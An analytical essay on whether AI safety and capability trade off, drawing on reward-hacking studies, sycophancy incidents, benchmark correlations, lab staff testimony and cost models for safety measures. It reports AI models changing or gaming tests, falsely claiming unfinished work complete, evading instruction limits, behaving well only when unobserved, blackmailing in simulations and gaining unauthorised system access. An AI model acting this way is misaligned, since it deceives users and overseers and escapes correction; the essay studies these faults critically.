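In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this as uncomfortable for users and also a possible safety risk, since many people had started asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

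OpenAI thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. A small group of users had also tried the update and seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it because of their reactions. The testers with doubts couldn't prove that they were right, which was also true of the people who had doubts the night before the Challenger launch.

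Sycophancy was a product fault that the ordinary measures of product quality had missed. A company that equated safety with what users rate highly would have made the model worse. OpenAI has since said that faults such as deception and unreliability can block a launch even when users' early reactions look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

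Reward hacking is a broader problem of the same kind. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, for example by changing a test so that broken code passes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects measurements from several groups. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. The coding company Cursor examined Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known programming benchmark and judged that 63% of its successful answers came from finding a known solution. Finding a known solution doesn't help a customer whose problem is new.

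Zhao and colleagues tested the gap more directly with SpecBench, a set of 30 programming projects. Each project has tests the model can see while it works and hidden tests that imitate real use. According to The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026), every leading model did almost perfectly on the visible tests but failed hidden ones. One program contained a 2,900-line table of memorised answers.

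Real users encounter this too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that models seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, for instance by declaring unfinished work complete or hiding errors. In another 2% or so, they seriously weakened or avoided checks on their work. Even at these low rates, a programmer who uses such a tool all day would encounter the problem often.

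### Does cheating on tests make a model less safe elsewhere?

As Rogero recounts, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. If so, fixing reward hacking, which annoys customers, might also prevent these much more serious faults.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment independently. They trained an open model with 70 billion weights on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and gave it hints about how to cheat. It could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. They then put the model in invented situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse. Bad behavior did not increase in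 runs where the model never learned to cheat, or when the researchers closed the loopholes.

Closing the loopholes therefore helped both safety and the product, but another remedy, called inoculation prompting, helped only safety. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Those models still cheated, but in the other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting could therefore leave a customer with a safer model that still fakes its results. It may also be unreliable, since Jose and Stastny cite another group's replication that found no measurable benefit.

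Models that learn to reward hack don't always get worse at programming. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers rewarded models for cheating and then gave them the same kinds of problem with correct tests. The models solved more problems than before on one benchmark and fewer on another. Practising on programming tasks may have taught them something useful even though they were cheating.

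Customers sometimes like it when a model finds a way around a restriction. In one customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to make a change that its instructions blocked directly. The benchmark counted this as a failure. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that testers and customers valued this kind of problem solving, but that it could count as reward hacking in other settings. More precise instructions stopped the behaviour.

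A business simulation gives a clearer example of a model being useful without being safe. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of the company's own document, says the model earned $8,017, against a previous record of $5,478. It also lists price-fixing, deception and false claims, and links them to a stronger drive to win. The summary doesn't separate the profit from cheating and the profit from better planning, but an owner who looked only at earnings would have had little reason to object.

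### Is the gain from helpfulness or from safety?

InstructGPT's results may show only that people like helpful models. Bai and colleagues note that its training included no separate work on harmlessness. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but the difference disappeared without that instruction. It had become better at following instructions, including bad ones, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

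Comparing a finished assistant with a raw model therefore combines two effects:

total change = (helpful model − raw model) + (helpful and harmless model − helpful model)

Suppose a raw model scores 50 for usefulness, training for helpfulness raises this to 65, and adding harmlessness training lowers it to 62. The whole process has made the model 12 points more useful, so the company can correctly report a negative alignment tax. Its product team can also be right to complain about the harmlessness training, which lowered the score by 3 points.

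Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained only to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at picking harmless ones, and the reverse was also true. Some of their early assistants suggested therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which made them far less useful. The researchers blamed this partly on having asked people to mark the more harmful answer in each pair, which taught the models what to avoid but not how to respond well to a difficult request.

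Training on more requests for help partly solved the problem. The later assistants were still very helpful, and they were much harder to provoke into causing harm than models trained only to help. Larger reward models were also better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness at once. So harmlessness training can reduce helpfulness much less than it did in those early assistants, but these results don't show that it can avoid any loss.

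Deliberate restrictions still make models less useful for some legitimate work. In tests of computer security skills such as writing attacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Opus 4.8. Its sister model, Fable 5, passes requests that look like this kind of work to Opus 4.8, so it does only about as well as the older model. A security engineer with a legitimate job therefore gets weaker help, though the restriction may well be worth it.

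### Could a pleasing model be hiding something?

Preference training rewards answers that look good to whoever judges them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes models that exploit the quirks of human evaluators instead of giving better answers. One critic of Berg and colleagues argued that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse by hiding failures that people would otherwise notice.

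Some evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Rogero reports that when Anthropic's researchers applied RLHF to a model that had learned to reward hack, the misbehaviour disappeared from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Someone trying the model in conversation would have thought the problem was fixed. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 account of another Anthropic experiment, similarly describes a model that was trained on tasks with known loopholes and misbehaved to get rewards, but looked aligned wherever nothing was obviously grading it.

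Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the wider misbehaviour by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). If the researchers had relied on what the model said, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the training had worked.

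Berg and colleagues answered their critic by asking what models would be like without preference training. They argued, probably correctly, that a model that readily explained how to make anthrax would be more dangerous than one that usually refuses. But preference training can reduce one danger while making another harder to see, so a developer needs evidence about both.

This becomes more difficult as models get better at recognising and influencing tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models scored well on the goal they could see but worse on hidden safety goals. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The company's pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this serious.

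The same investigation gives some reason for optimism. In a simulation based on the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Extra alignment training also reduced the models' tendency to explain away evidence that they were doing real harm. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would behave in real situations.

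Berg and colleagues themselves don't expect RLHF to work on much more advanced systems, so InstructGPT's gains are weak evidence that RLHF would improve a model that can mislead its judges.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

A company might also report a capability gain as a safety gain. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often popular safety tests would allow this.

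They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. For each safety test, they then ranked the models by capability and by safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In every row below, a higher safety score means a safer model.

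| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people from different groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
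| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The top three safety tests correlate with general capability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were strongly correlated with capability, so a company could improve its score on them by building a larger model, without doing any safety work.

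The table also suggests where safety and capability naturally go together. More capable models know more facts and understand moral questions better, so those scores are likely to rise anyway. They also gain knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, which a developer has to remove or restrict deliberately.

Ren and colleagues compared different models, so their correlations don't measure what a particular alignment method does to one model. InstructGPT's lower rate of invented facts can't be due to size, because Ouyang and colleagues gave it the same design as GPT-3. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed is a sensible way to test a method, but they doubt that companies will keep doing it once a test becomes popular and using a bigger model is an easier way to get a high score.

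The correlations may also change. The more capable models in the study were more sycophantic, but Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor. That suggests developers can reverse such a trend if they work on it. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test report how closely its scores correlate with capability, which would at least make such changes visible.

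### A rule for telling when they coincide

Fixing a safety fault is likely to make a model more useful when the fault hurts the user and the user can notice it. The cases above differ mainly in these two respects.

| Fault | Does it hurt the user? | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that unfinished code works | Yes | Usually, when the program fails |
| Flatters the user | Yes | Often only later |
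| Fixes prices to raise profits | No, it hurts buyers | Perhaps, but has little reason to object |
| Explains how to make a weapon | No, it hurts other people | Yes, and asked for it |
| Behaves well only during tests | Possibly | No |

The false claim about code is the only clear case in which customers would push a company towards the safer model. They might eventually do so with flattery too, if the company measures more than their first reaction. Helping to make a weapon is what Anthropic (2026) calls harmful compliance, where the request itself is harmful, so the safer model is meant to be less useful for it.

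A company can test whether a method makes a model both safer and more useful by applying it to one copy of the model and leaving another copy alone. It then needs to compare the two copies on a measure of usefulness that includes hidden tests or long-term results, and on a safety measure that doesn't simply rise with capability. If the only safety scores that improve are ones that would also improve with a bigger model, the method has probably made the model a better product, but there is little reason to call it safer.

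## Does the cost framing change what researchers in AI labs work on?

Nobody has shown that describing safety as a cost changes what researchers in AI labs work on. No AI lab seems to have published a test that changed only how managers described safety. The available evidence is a survey of alignment researchers' opinions, interviews with people who work on AI ethics, and public statements by current and former lab staff. Most of it points to product launches, competition and rewards, rather than wording, as the influences on researchers' work, although one set of interviews suggests that how staff describe ethics work affects which parts of it get done.

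### How alignment researchers see the trade-off

In 2024 AE Studio, the company behind the argument for a negative alignment tax, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. As Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, explain, respondents rated two statements on a five-point scale:

- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."
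- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."

*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 65% of respondents disagreed with the first and about 70% with the second. When asked to predict what other alignment researchers thought, respondents wrongly expected the community to see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

That mistake could affect what people work on. A researcher who expects colleagues to disapprove of a project that might improve capability may never propose it, even if most of them would have liked the idea. But the survey didn't ask whether this had happened to anyone.

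The statements were also easy to reject. A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that "some probability" could be tiny, and that "mutually exclusive" means no overlap at all. Someone who thinks alignment work usually greatly reduces capability could disagree with both statements, so the 65% is not an estimate of how many researchers reject the cost framing.

Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents see capability research moving so fast that alignment work could hardly speed it up. They do not conclude that respondents think safety and capability help each other. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, an earlier account of the same survey.

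AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through a post on LessWrong, and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each one whose work was funded by a grant. It donated $3,720, enough for 93 people. Of those 93, 37 chose AI Safety Camp, a training programme, so people connected with it may be overrepresented. Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the survey was not a sample of lab staff and did not target the product managers and capability researchers whose reaction to the cost framing matters most.

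The sponsor, AE Studio, also had an interest in the result. It says it prioritises methods that improve both alignment and capability, and it opened its case for a negative tax with these figures. It published the anonymised answers, so readers can check its interpretation.

The survey's respondents were most excited about testing models and about interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Berg and colleagues suspect that these fields are popular because progress in them is quick, measurable and prestigious. If so, the prospect of visible results may guide researchers more than any general view of safety's cost to capability, but the survey didn't cover their reasons.

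### The missing staff surveys

A safety climate survey inside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, would be much better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026.

AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, is anonymously surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, using a questionnaire it worked on with Coventry University. The questionnaire covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, and AIWI has promised a report. The results could show whether staff keep quiet about problems, but probably not whether the cost framing is the reason, because the topics AIWI lists don't include how managers talk about safety.

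The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also uses a survey, but the companies fill it in. Sixteen of its questions are about whistleblowing policies. A company can describe its policy accurately without knowing whether its staff would dare to use it.

Researchers who try to interview staff have trouble finding volunteers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) got eight interviews from 37 requests, despite relying on personal connections. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop AI safety tests, reports the same difficulty. Those who agree to talk may be unusually frustrated or unusually secure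 in their jobs, so their answers can't show how common a problem is.

### Which ethics work gets done

The interview studies cover technology companies in general, and mostly concern issues such as fairness and privacy rather than alignment. But like safety staff at an AI lab, the people interviewed have to persuade a product team to do something it hadn't planned.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, product teams sounded supportive, and one interviewee said colleagues typically responded that they were happy to help. The ethics staff still struggled to get their work done, for three reasons. These companies organised power around product launches, so a fix that might delay a launch could easily never be made. They also rewarded results they could measure, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Finally, frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics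 staff depended on. This fits Zohar and Luria's account well, since colleagues spoke encouragingly about ethics work that their companies did little to reward.

More recent interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research found much the same. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that the engineers could easily name the risks in their systems and the safeguards they wanted. They blamed their failure to act on deadlines, box-ticking and rewards that favour speed over rigour. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said that raising concerns hurt engineers professionally. The report is a press release and doesn't give the number of interviews.

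Martelaro and colleagues found something closer to the cost framing. In industries without strict regulation, teams often skipped hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could fail, partly because they saw it as very time-consuming. They may have been right about the time. One interviewee had developed a new method of hazard analysis and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for the team's schedule.

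One company in the same interviews changed what it rewarded instead. It invited employees to submit papers on possible failures and paid a bonus if a predicted failure later occurred.

The best evidence that descriptions matter comes from *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), a study based on interviews with 26 people working on AI ethics in US companies. They had little authority over products, but when they presented ethics as regulatory compliance or quality assurance, product teams made some of the changes they wanted. Concerns that fitted neither description tended not to lead to changes. The paper calls the result "minimum viable ethics", a narrow version of the job that leaves out whatever a company can't see as a legal or product problem.

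The people doing the work say the description did influence it. It probably succeeded because it matched what product teams already had to deliver, so even here the effect of the words is hard to separate from the effect of incentives. None of this involved calling ethics a tax, but it does support the earlier worry that a product framing would neglect problems customers can't see, such as a model that behaves well only during tests.

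### Resignations, closed teams and dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It called the team its chief basic research bet and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team.

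Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month *Fortune*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never come close to receiving its promised share of computing power.

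Leike, who wrote the careful account of three alignment taxes described earlier, thought of alignment as a tax and still gave it high priority. He blamed the company's priorities, not its vocabulary. OpenAI had introduced the team in very flattering terms, but the team still had to compete with products for chips, because a chip running alignment experiments can't train or run a product at the same time. This case is evidence against the idea that a better description is enough to protect safety work. We can't tell from it whether a worse description does harm, since nobody has published the conversations in which OpenAI's managers turned the team down.

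Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a blog post, lists more departures. Miles Brundage left OpenAI's AGI Readiness team in October 2024, saying that no frontier lab was ready for AGI (AI that matches people at most kinds of work). In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment. The post treats these events as one pattern, and notes that most of the people who left gave up a lot of money to speak publicly, which is a reason to think they were sincere. But closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, because the members may carry on elsewhere in the company. To tell whether OpenAI did less safety work afterwards, we would need to know what happened to the staff and the budget. Even a reorganisation with no ill intent could do damage if it broke up working relationships, as the reorganisations in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* did.

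AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories* reports that OpenAI cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. A rush to release would be enough to explain that cut, however managers described the evaluations.

The dismissals of October 2026 are harder to interpret, because the two sides disagree about what happened. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the Associated Press reports that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator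 METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

Nobody in either account describes safety as a cost, so the cost framing doesn't help explain the decision. The dismissals could still affect what the remaining researchers do. Colleagues may become more careful with confidential documents if they believe OpenAI, or stop raising problems with outsiders if they believe the three researchers. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement. If so, the language that influenced safety culture at OpenAI was about loyalty and secrecy rather than cost.

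### What staff said in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

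Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead.

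These people think safety matters enormously, although the cost framing might be expected to make it seem unimportant. They or their colleagues go on building more capable models anyway. Their employers don't seem to use the cost framing much in public. Nolan reports that executives at both companies have tried to argue that safety and capability are not inherently in conflict, because more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better. If talk of a conflict were the main problem, this message should have helped. But we don't know what the same executives say in internal meetings, where it would matter.

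The reports about safety climate are worse. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' unreleased models could be released safely. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

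OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It pointed to a recent delay in training. Neither company denied a conflict, unlike the NASA managers who told investigators after the Columbia accident that they had felt no schedule pressure.

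The two dozen sources either approached a journalist or were found by one, so we can't infer from them what share of staff agree. A larger group, 1,134 employees of AI companies, had by 28 July 2026 signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement calling for ways to slow the automation of AI development. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. They included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so concern about the pace isn't limited to junior staff who have no say in it. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. Some of them may have feared their employers, though people have other reasons to keep their names off a public list.

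Many people at these companies seem to think safety ranks too low, and they are complaining loudly. This also seems to conflict with the last step of the argument against the cost framing, that staff who think safety ranks low report fewer problems. But a researcher who noticed an odd test result and decided not to mention it wouldn't appear in any of these articles.

### What the companies' safety documents promise

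In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%.

One criterion covered risk culture, roughly whether awareness of risk is part of everyday work. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower, which means their frameworks contain little or nothing on the subject. NVIDIA scored 75% for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%.

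These scores don't measure how much staff care about safety, because Stelling and colleagues graded documents and didn't survey anyone. Anthropic earned its 50% for requiring staff to take regular information security training. xAI earned the same score for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. According to AIWI, xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down, and they note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the published test results it had promised in its framework.

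A low score is still mildly informative, because these companies were writing for regulators and the public and had strong reasons to sound careful. Most of them apparently didn't think a safety policy should cover culture. On a separate criterion, whether staff can speak up, Anthropic scored 90% for promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contracts that stop former employees from criticising it on safety. If staff believe those promises, they could affect behaviour however managers talk about cost.

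### Could something else explain the same decisions?

Competition explains more of these cases than the cost framing does. Coxon and Marks both mention it, and some of the frameworks provide evidence that doesn't depend on testimony. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them lower their standards together. Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic also supports this explanation. If he is right, their staff think quite differently about safety, but both companies are racing, so the cause of the race is probably something they share. However, he is only one witness, and he had fallen out with both companies.

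Nobody has a good comparison group, however. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) examines how competitive pressure may push ethical concerns aside at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All four face intense competition, so comparing them can't show what a similar company would do without that pressure.

Competition also affects researchers partly through what people tell each other. Staff who believe that a less careful company will win if theirs slows down have a reason to keep going even if they rank safety above everything else. Whether or not that belief is true, managers can encourage or question it. If language does affect what researchers in these labs work on, describing AI development as a race seems more likely to be responsible than describing safety as a tax.

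Investors are another plausible cause. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026), Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, which they will have to earn back. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to keep releasing better models. The share sales can't explain why OpenAI closed the Superalignment team more than two years earlier, although it already depended on outside investors then. Mills also notes that some people expect the threat of lawsuits, another financial pressure, to push companies towards safer products.

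Promotion and pay might matter more to an individual researcher than rivals or investors. The interviews at other technology companies support this, since people there said their companies rewarded launches and measurable results but not careful testing. There is almost no public evidence about the frontier labs, and none of the reports above describes how Anthropic or OpenAI treats safety work in promotion decisions. A lab could check this fairly easily from its own records by comparing the promotions and pay of researchers who delayed a release over a safety concern with those of similar colleagues who didn't.

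Finally, the most safety-minded people may leave. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 40 of whom would delay a release over an unexplained test result. Twenty of those 40 resign, and the lab replaces them with 20 new people, five of whom would delay. The number willing to delay has fallen from 40 to 25, although nobody has changed their mind. Anyone who surveyed the lab before and after might conclude that its way of talking about safety had made individual researchers less willing to delay.

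We don't know how large this effect is. The researchers who resign publicly are a small part of these companies' staff, and some of them strengthen another lab. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. The framing may also cause some of the departures, if people leave because they dislike how managers talk about safety. Repeated surveys of the same researchers, including those who leave, could help distinguish changes in researchers' views from changes in who works at each lab.

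## Can stating the cost of safety openly protect it?

The best argument for stating the cost openly is that an AI company's release dates, computing budget and staff numbers already limit its safety work, whether or not anyone mentions the cost. A safety team that knows these limits, and how much time and computing each precaution takes, can choose the precautions that reduce risk most. Otherwise someone else chooses, probably a manager trying to meet a release date. A vague assurance that safety and capability go together may then do more harm than calling safety a "tax", because it doesn't require anyone to set aside time or chips for safety work.

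### Choosing precautions within a budget

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris's June 2026 post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, sets out this reasoning. It starts from a developer with a limited safety budget. As with Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax, people who want more safety can find better methods or get the budget raised. At the extreme, a bigger budget might mean not training or releasing a model whose risks the developer can't manage.

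One of Shlegeris's definitions of usefulness compares a developer's rate of progress with what it would be if the developer ignored the risk from its own AI's actions. By this definition, a precaution might reduce usefulness as much as slowing down all the developer's staff and computers by 20% would.

Suppose a company wants to let a new coding agent work on its internal systems. It puts the chance of serious damage within a year at 20%, and it will give up 6% of the agent's usefulness to reduce that. Its engineers propose three measures (all the figures are invented):

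| Measure | Usefulness lost | Reduction in risk | Reduction per 1% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model checks what the agent does | 2% | 3 points | 1.5 |
| A person approves access to sensitive systems | 4% | 4 points | 1.0 |
| Ten more weeks of testing | 10% | 5 points | 0.5 |

If the effects add together, the first two measures fit within the company's budget and lower the risk to 13%. Testing reduces the risk most, but it exceeds the budget on its own, so a researcher who argues only for testing may not get any measure adopted.

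Suppose automating part of the testing cuts its cost to 4%. The company can then combine the testing with the second model and reduce the risk to 12% on the same budget. If the managers instead raise the budget to 16%, the company can afford all three measures at their original prices, and the risk falls to 8%.

A real company would know the costs much better than the risk reductions. It can estimate the sales it would lose in ten weeks, but nobody can say precisely how much ten weeks of testing would lower the chance of a rare disaster. A manager may well trust the sales estimate more than a guess about risk. This is a weakness of the whole approach, and it resembles what ethics staff at technology companies told interviewers about benefits that were hard to measure.

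### Where the model helps and where it fails

Shlegeris considers two kinds of developer. One takes the risk seriously but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it thinks letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. The other cares much less about the risk but will make some concessions to people it needs, such as valuable employees who might quit. Those employees can choose what to ask for and can see from the inside whether the company keeps its word. In both cases it makes sense to look for the most safety for a given cost.

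He also thinks the exercise helped his own team. People at AI companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things, and having to consider costs improved the team's proposals. It also helped the team understand how safety staff inside the companies think.

This reasoning implies that capability research would increase the safety budget, because a developer that can make faster progress gains less from each further bit of speed and so should be willing to spend more on safety. Shlegeris notes that the effect is weaker than it looks, because advances leak to other companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. Even so, a company could use this argument to present almost any capability work as a contribution to safety.

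The model fails when a company chooses safety measures to satisfy somebody with different beliefs, such as a regulator, the public or poorly informed staff. In the example, suppose legislators find "ten more weeks of testing" much easier to understand than a second AI model monitoring the first. The company then gives up 10% of the agent's usefulness to reduce the risk to 15%, when it could have reduced it to 13% by giving up only 6%.

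Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly the more important kind. For them, he suggests asking how hard it would be to get a company to adopt each measure. That depends partly on cost, but also on how easy the measure is to explain, who likes it, and whether outsiders can check that the company has carried it out.

He also worries that taking the companies' perspective has made him think too much about what to do with weak influence, and too little about how to bring about major changes in the way they handle dangerous AI. He says he has become less keen on relying on a few insiders using measures that require little of the companies, and more keen on pushing companies to make bigger trade-offs.

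Shlegeris cares a great deal about safety and uses the cost framing carefully. He says he may have got used to asking for less as a result, though he doesn't report ranking safety any lower. This is only one person's impression of his own thinking, but it bears directly on whether the framing does harm.

### Trade-offs that better methods won't remove

Steven Byrnes argues that some trade-offs between safety and capability are unavoidable, in a post on safety "dials" that LessWrong lists under its alignment tax entry. A dial is any choice where one end makes an AI safer but less capable and the other end does the reverse. If he is right, companies will still have costs to discuss even if better training methods remove other trade-offs, as they removed much of the loss on reasoning tests.

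Testing before release is one of his examples. Some testing improves capability, because developers learn how their model works, but beyond a certain point it takes people and computing power away from building the next model. Another example is how much access an AI has. An AI with money and unfiltered internet access can achieve more, but it can also do more damage if something is wrong with it. Requiring humans to understand a plan before the AI carries it out makes the AI slower and rules out some plans.

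Byrnes dislikes these dials because he expects some ambitious or desperate people to turn them towards capability. But he thinks it is a mistake to reject a safety proposal just because it has one, and more useful to ask how big the cost is and how to reduce it. He would reject a proposal if a safe AI could never match an unsafe one, however much time and computing power it had, and was also too weak to help with safety research.

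A reader accepted most of this but objected to the word "tax". The reader observed that in American and British politics, people who want to stop the government doing something tend to call it a tax, while people who want it done call it enforcement. Calling a precaution a tax therefore helps its opponents. I don't think Byrnes really disagreed. Byrnes replied that cost matters even with enforcement, because more people will comply with a 0.1% tax than with an 80% one.

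 An engineer can report that a check uses 20% more computing power without calling it a tax.

Counting the cost can even rescue a precaution that sounds hopeless. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an essay on the EA Forum, considers a check that makes an action 100 times as expensive. No company would apply it to everything. If it applies the check to one action in a thousand, though, the average cost per action is

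0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

or about 10% more than before. The company has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and any it misses get no extra protection. But a manager who heard only "a hundred times the cost" would have dismissed the idea.

### What leaders teach by giving something up

A sacrifice decision is a choice to give up one goal to protect another. In *How to design a safety organization*, David Woods (2012), a safety researcher who advised the board that investigated the Columbia accident, describes output as an acute goal that people feel pressure to meet every day, and safety as a chronic one. Under pressure, people sacrifice the chronic goal a little at a time, as in Rasmussen's model of drift. Woods calls it a paradox that "safety investments are most important when least affordable". To sacrifice output instead, someone has to act deliberately while the evidence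 of danger is still weak and the schedule is tight.

Zohar and Luria's account suggests why admitting the cost might help. When a leader gives up output for safety, staff learn that safety ranks higher, but only if they can see that the company lost something. If a manager insists that the company lost nothing from a delay, staff learn only that it is careful when this requires no sacrifice.

This combines two theories, and nobody seems to have tested the combination. Zohar and Polachek's factory trial is a reason not to mention the cost too often, since safety there improved while supervisors were talking less about speed. A leader can acknowledge a cost when making the decision without repeating it every week.

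Woods also sees a danger in safety staff who only hold up work. He calls their problem "cold water and an empty gun". They raise doubts that stop work (the cold water), but have little to offer when managers ask how to fix the problem within the schedule (the empty gun). Managers listen to them for a while after an accident, but push them aside as the memory fades. Woods says this happened at NASA before both shuttle disasters.

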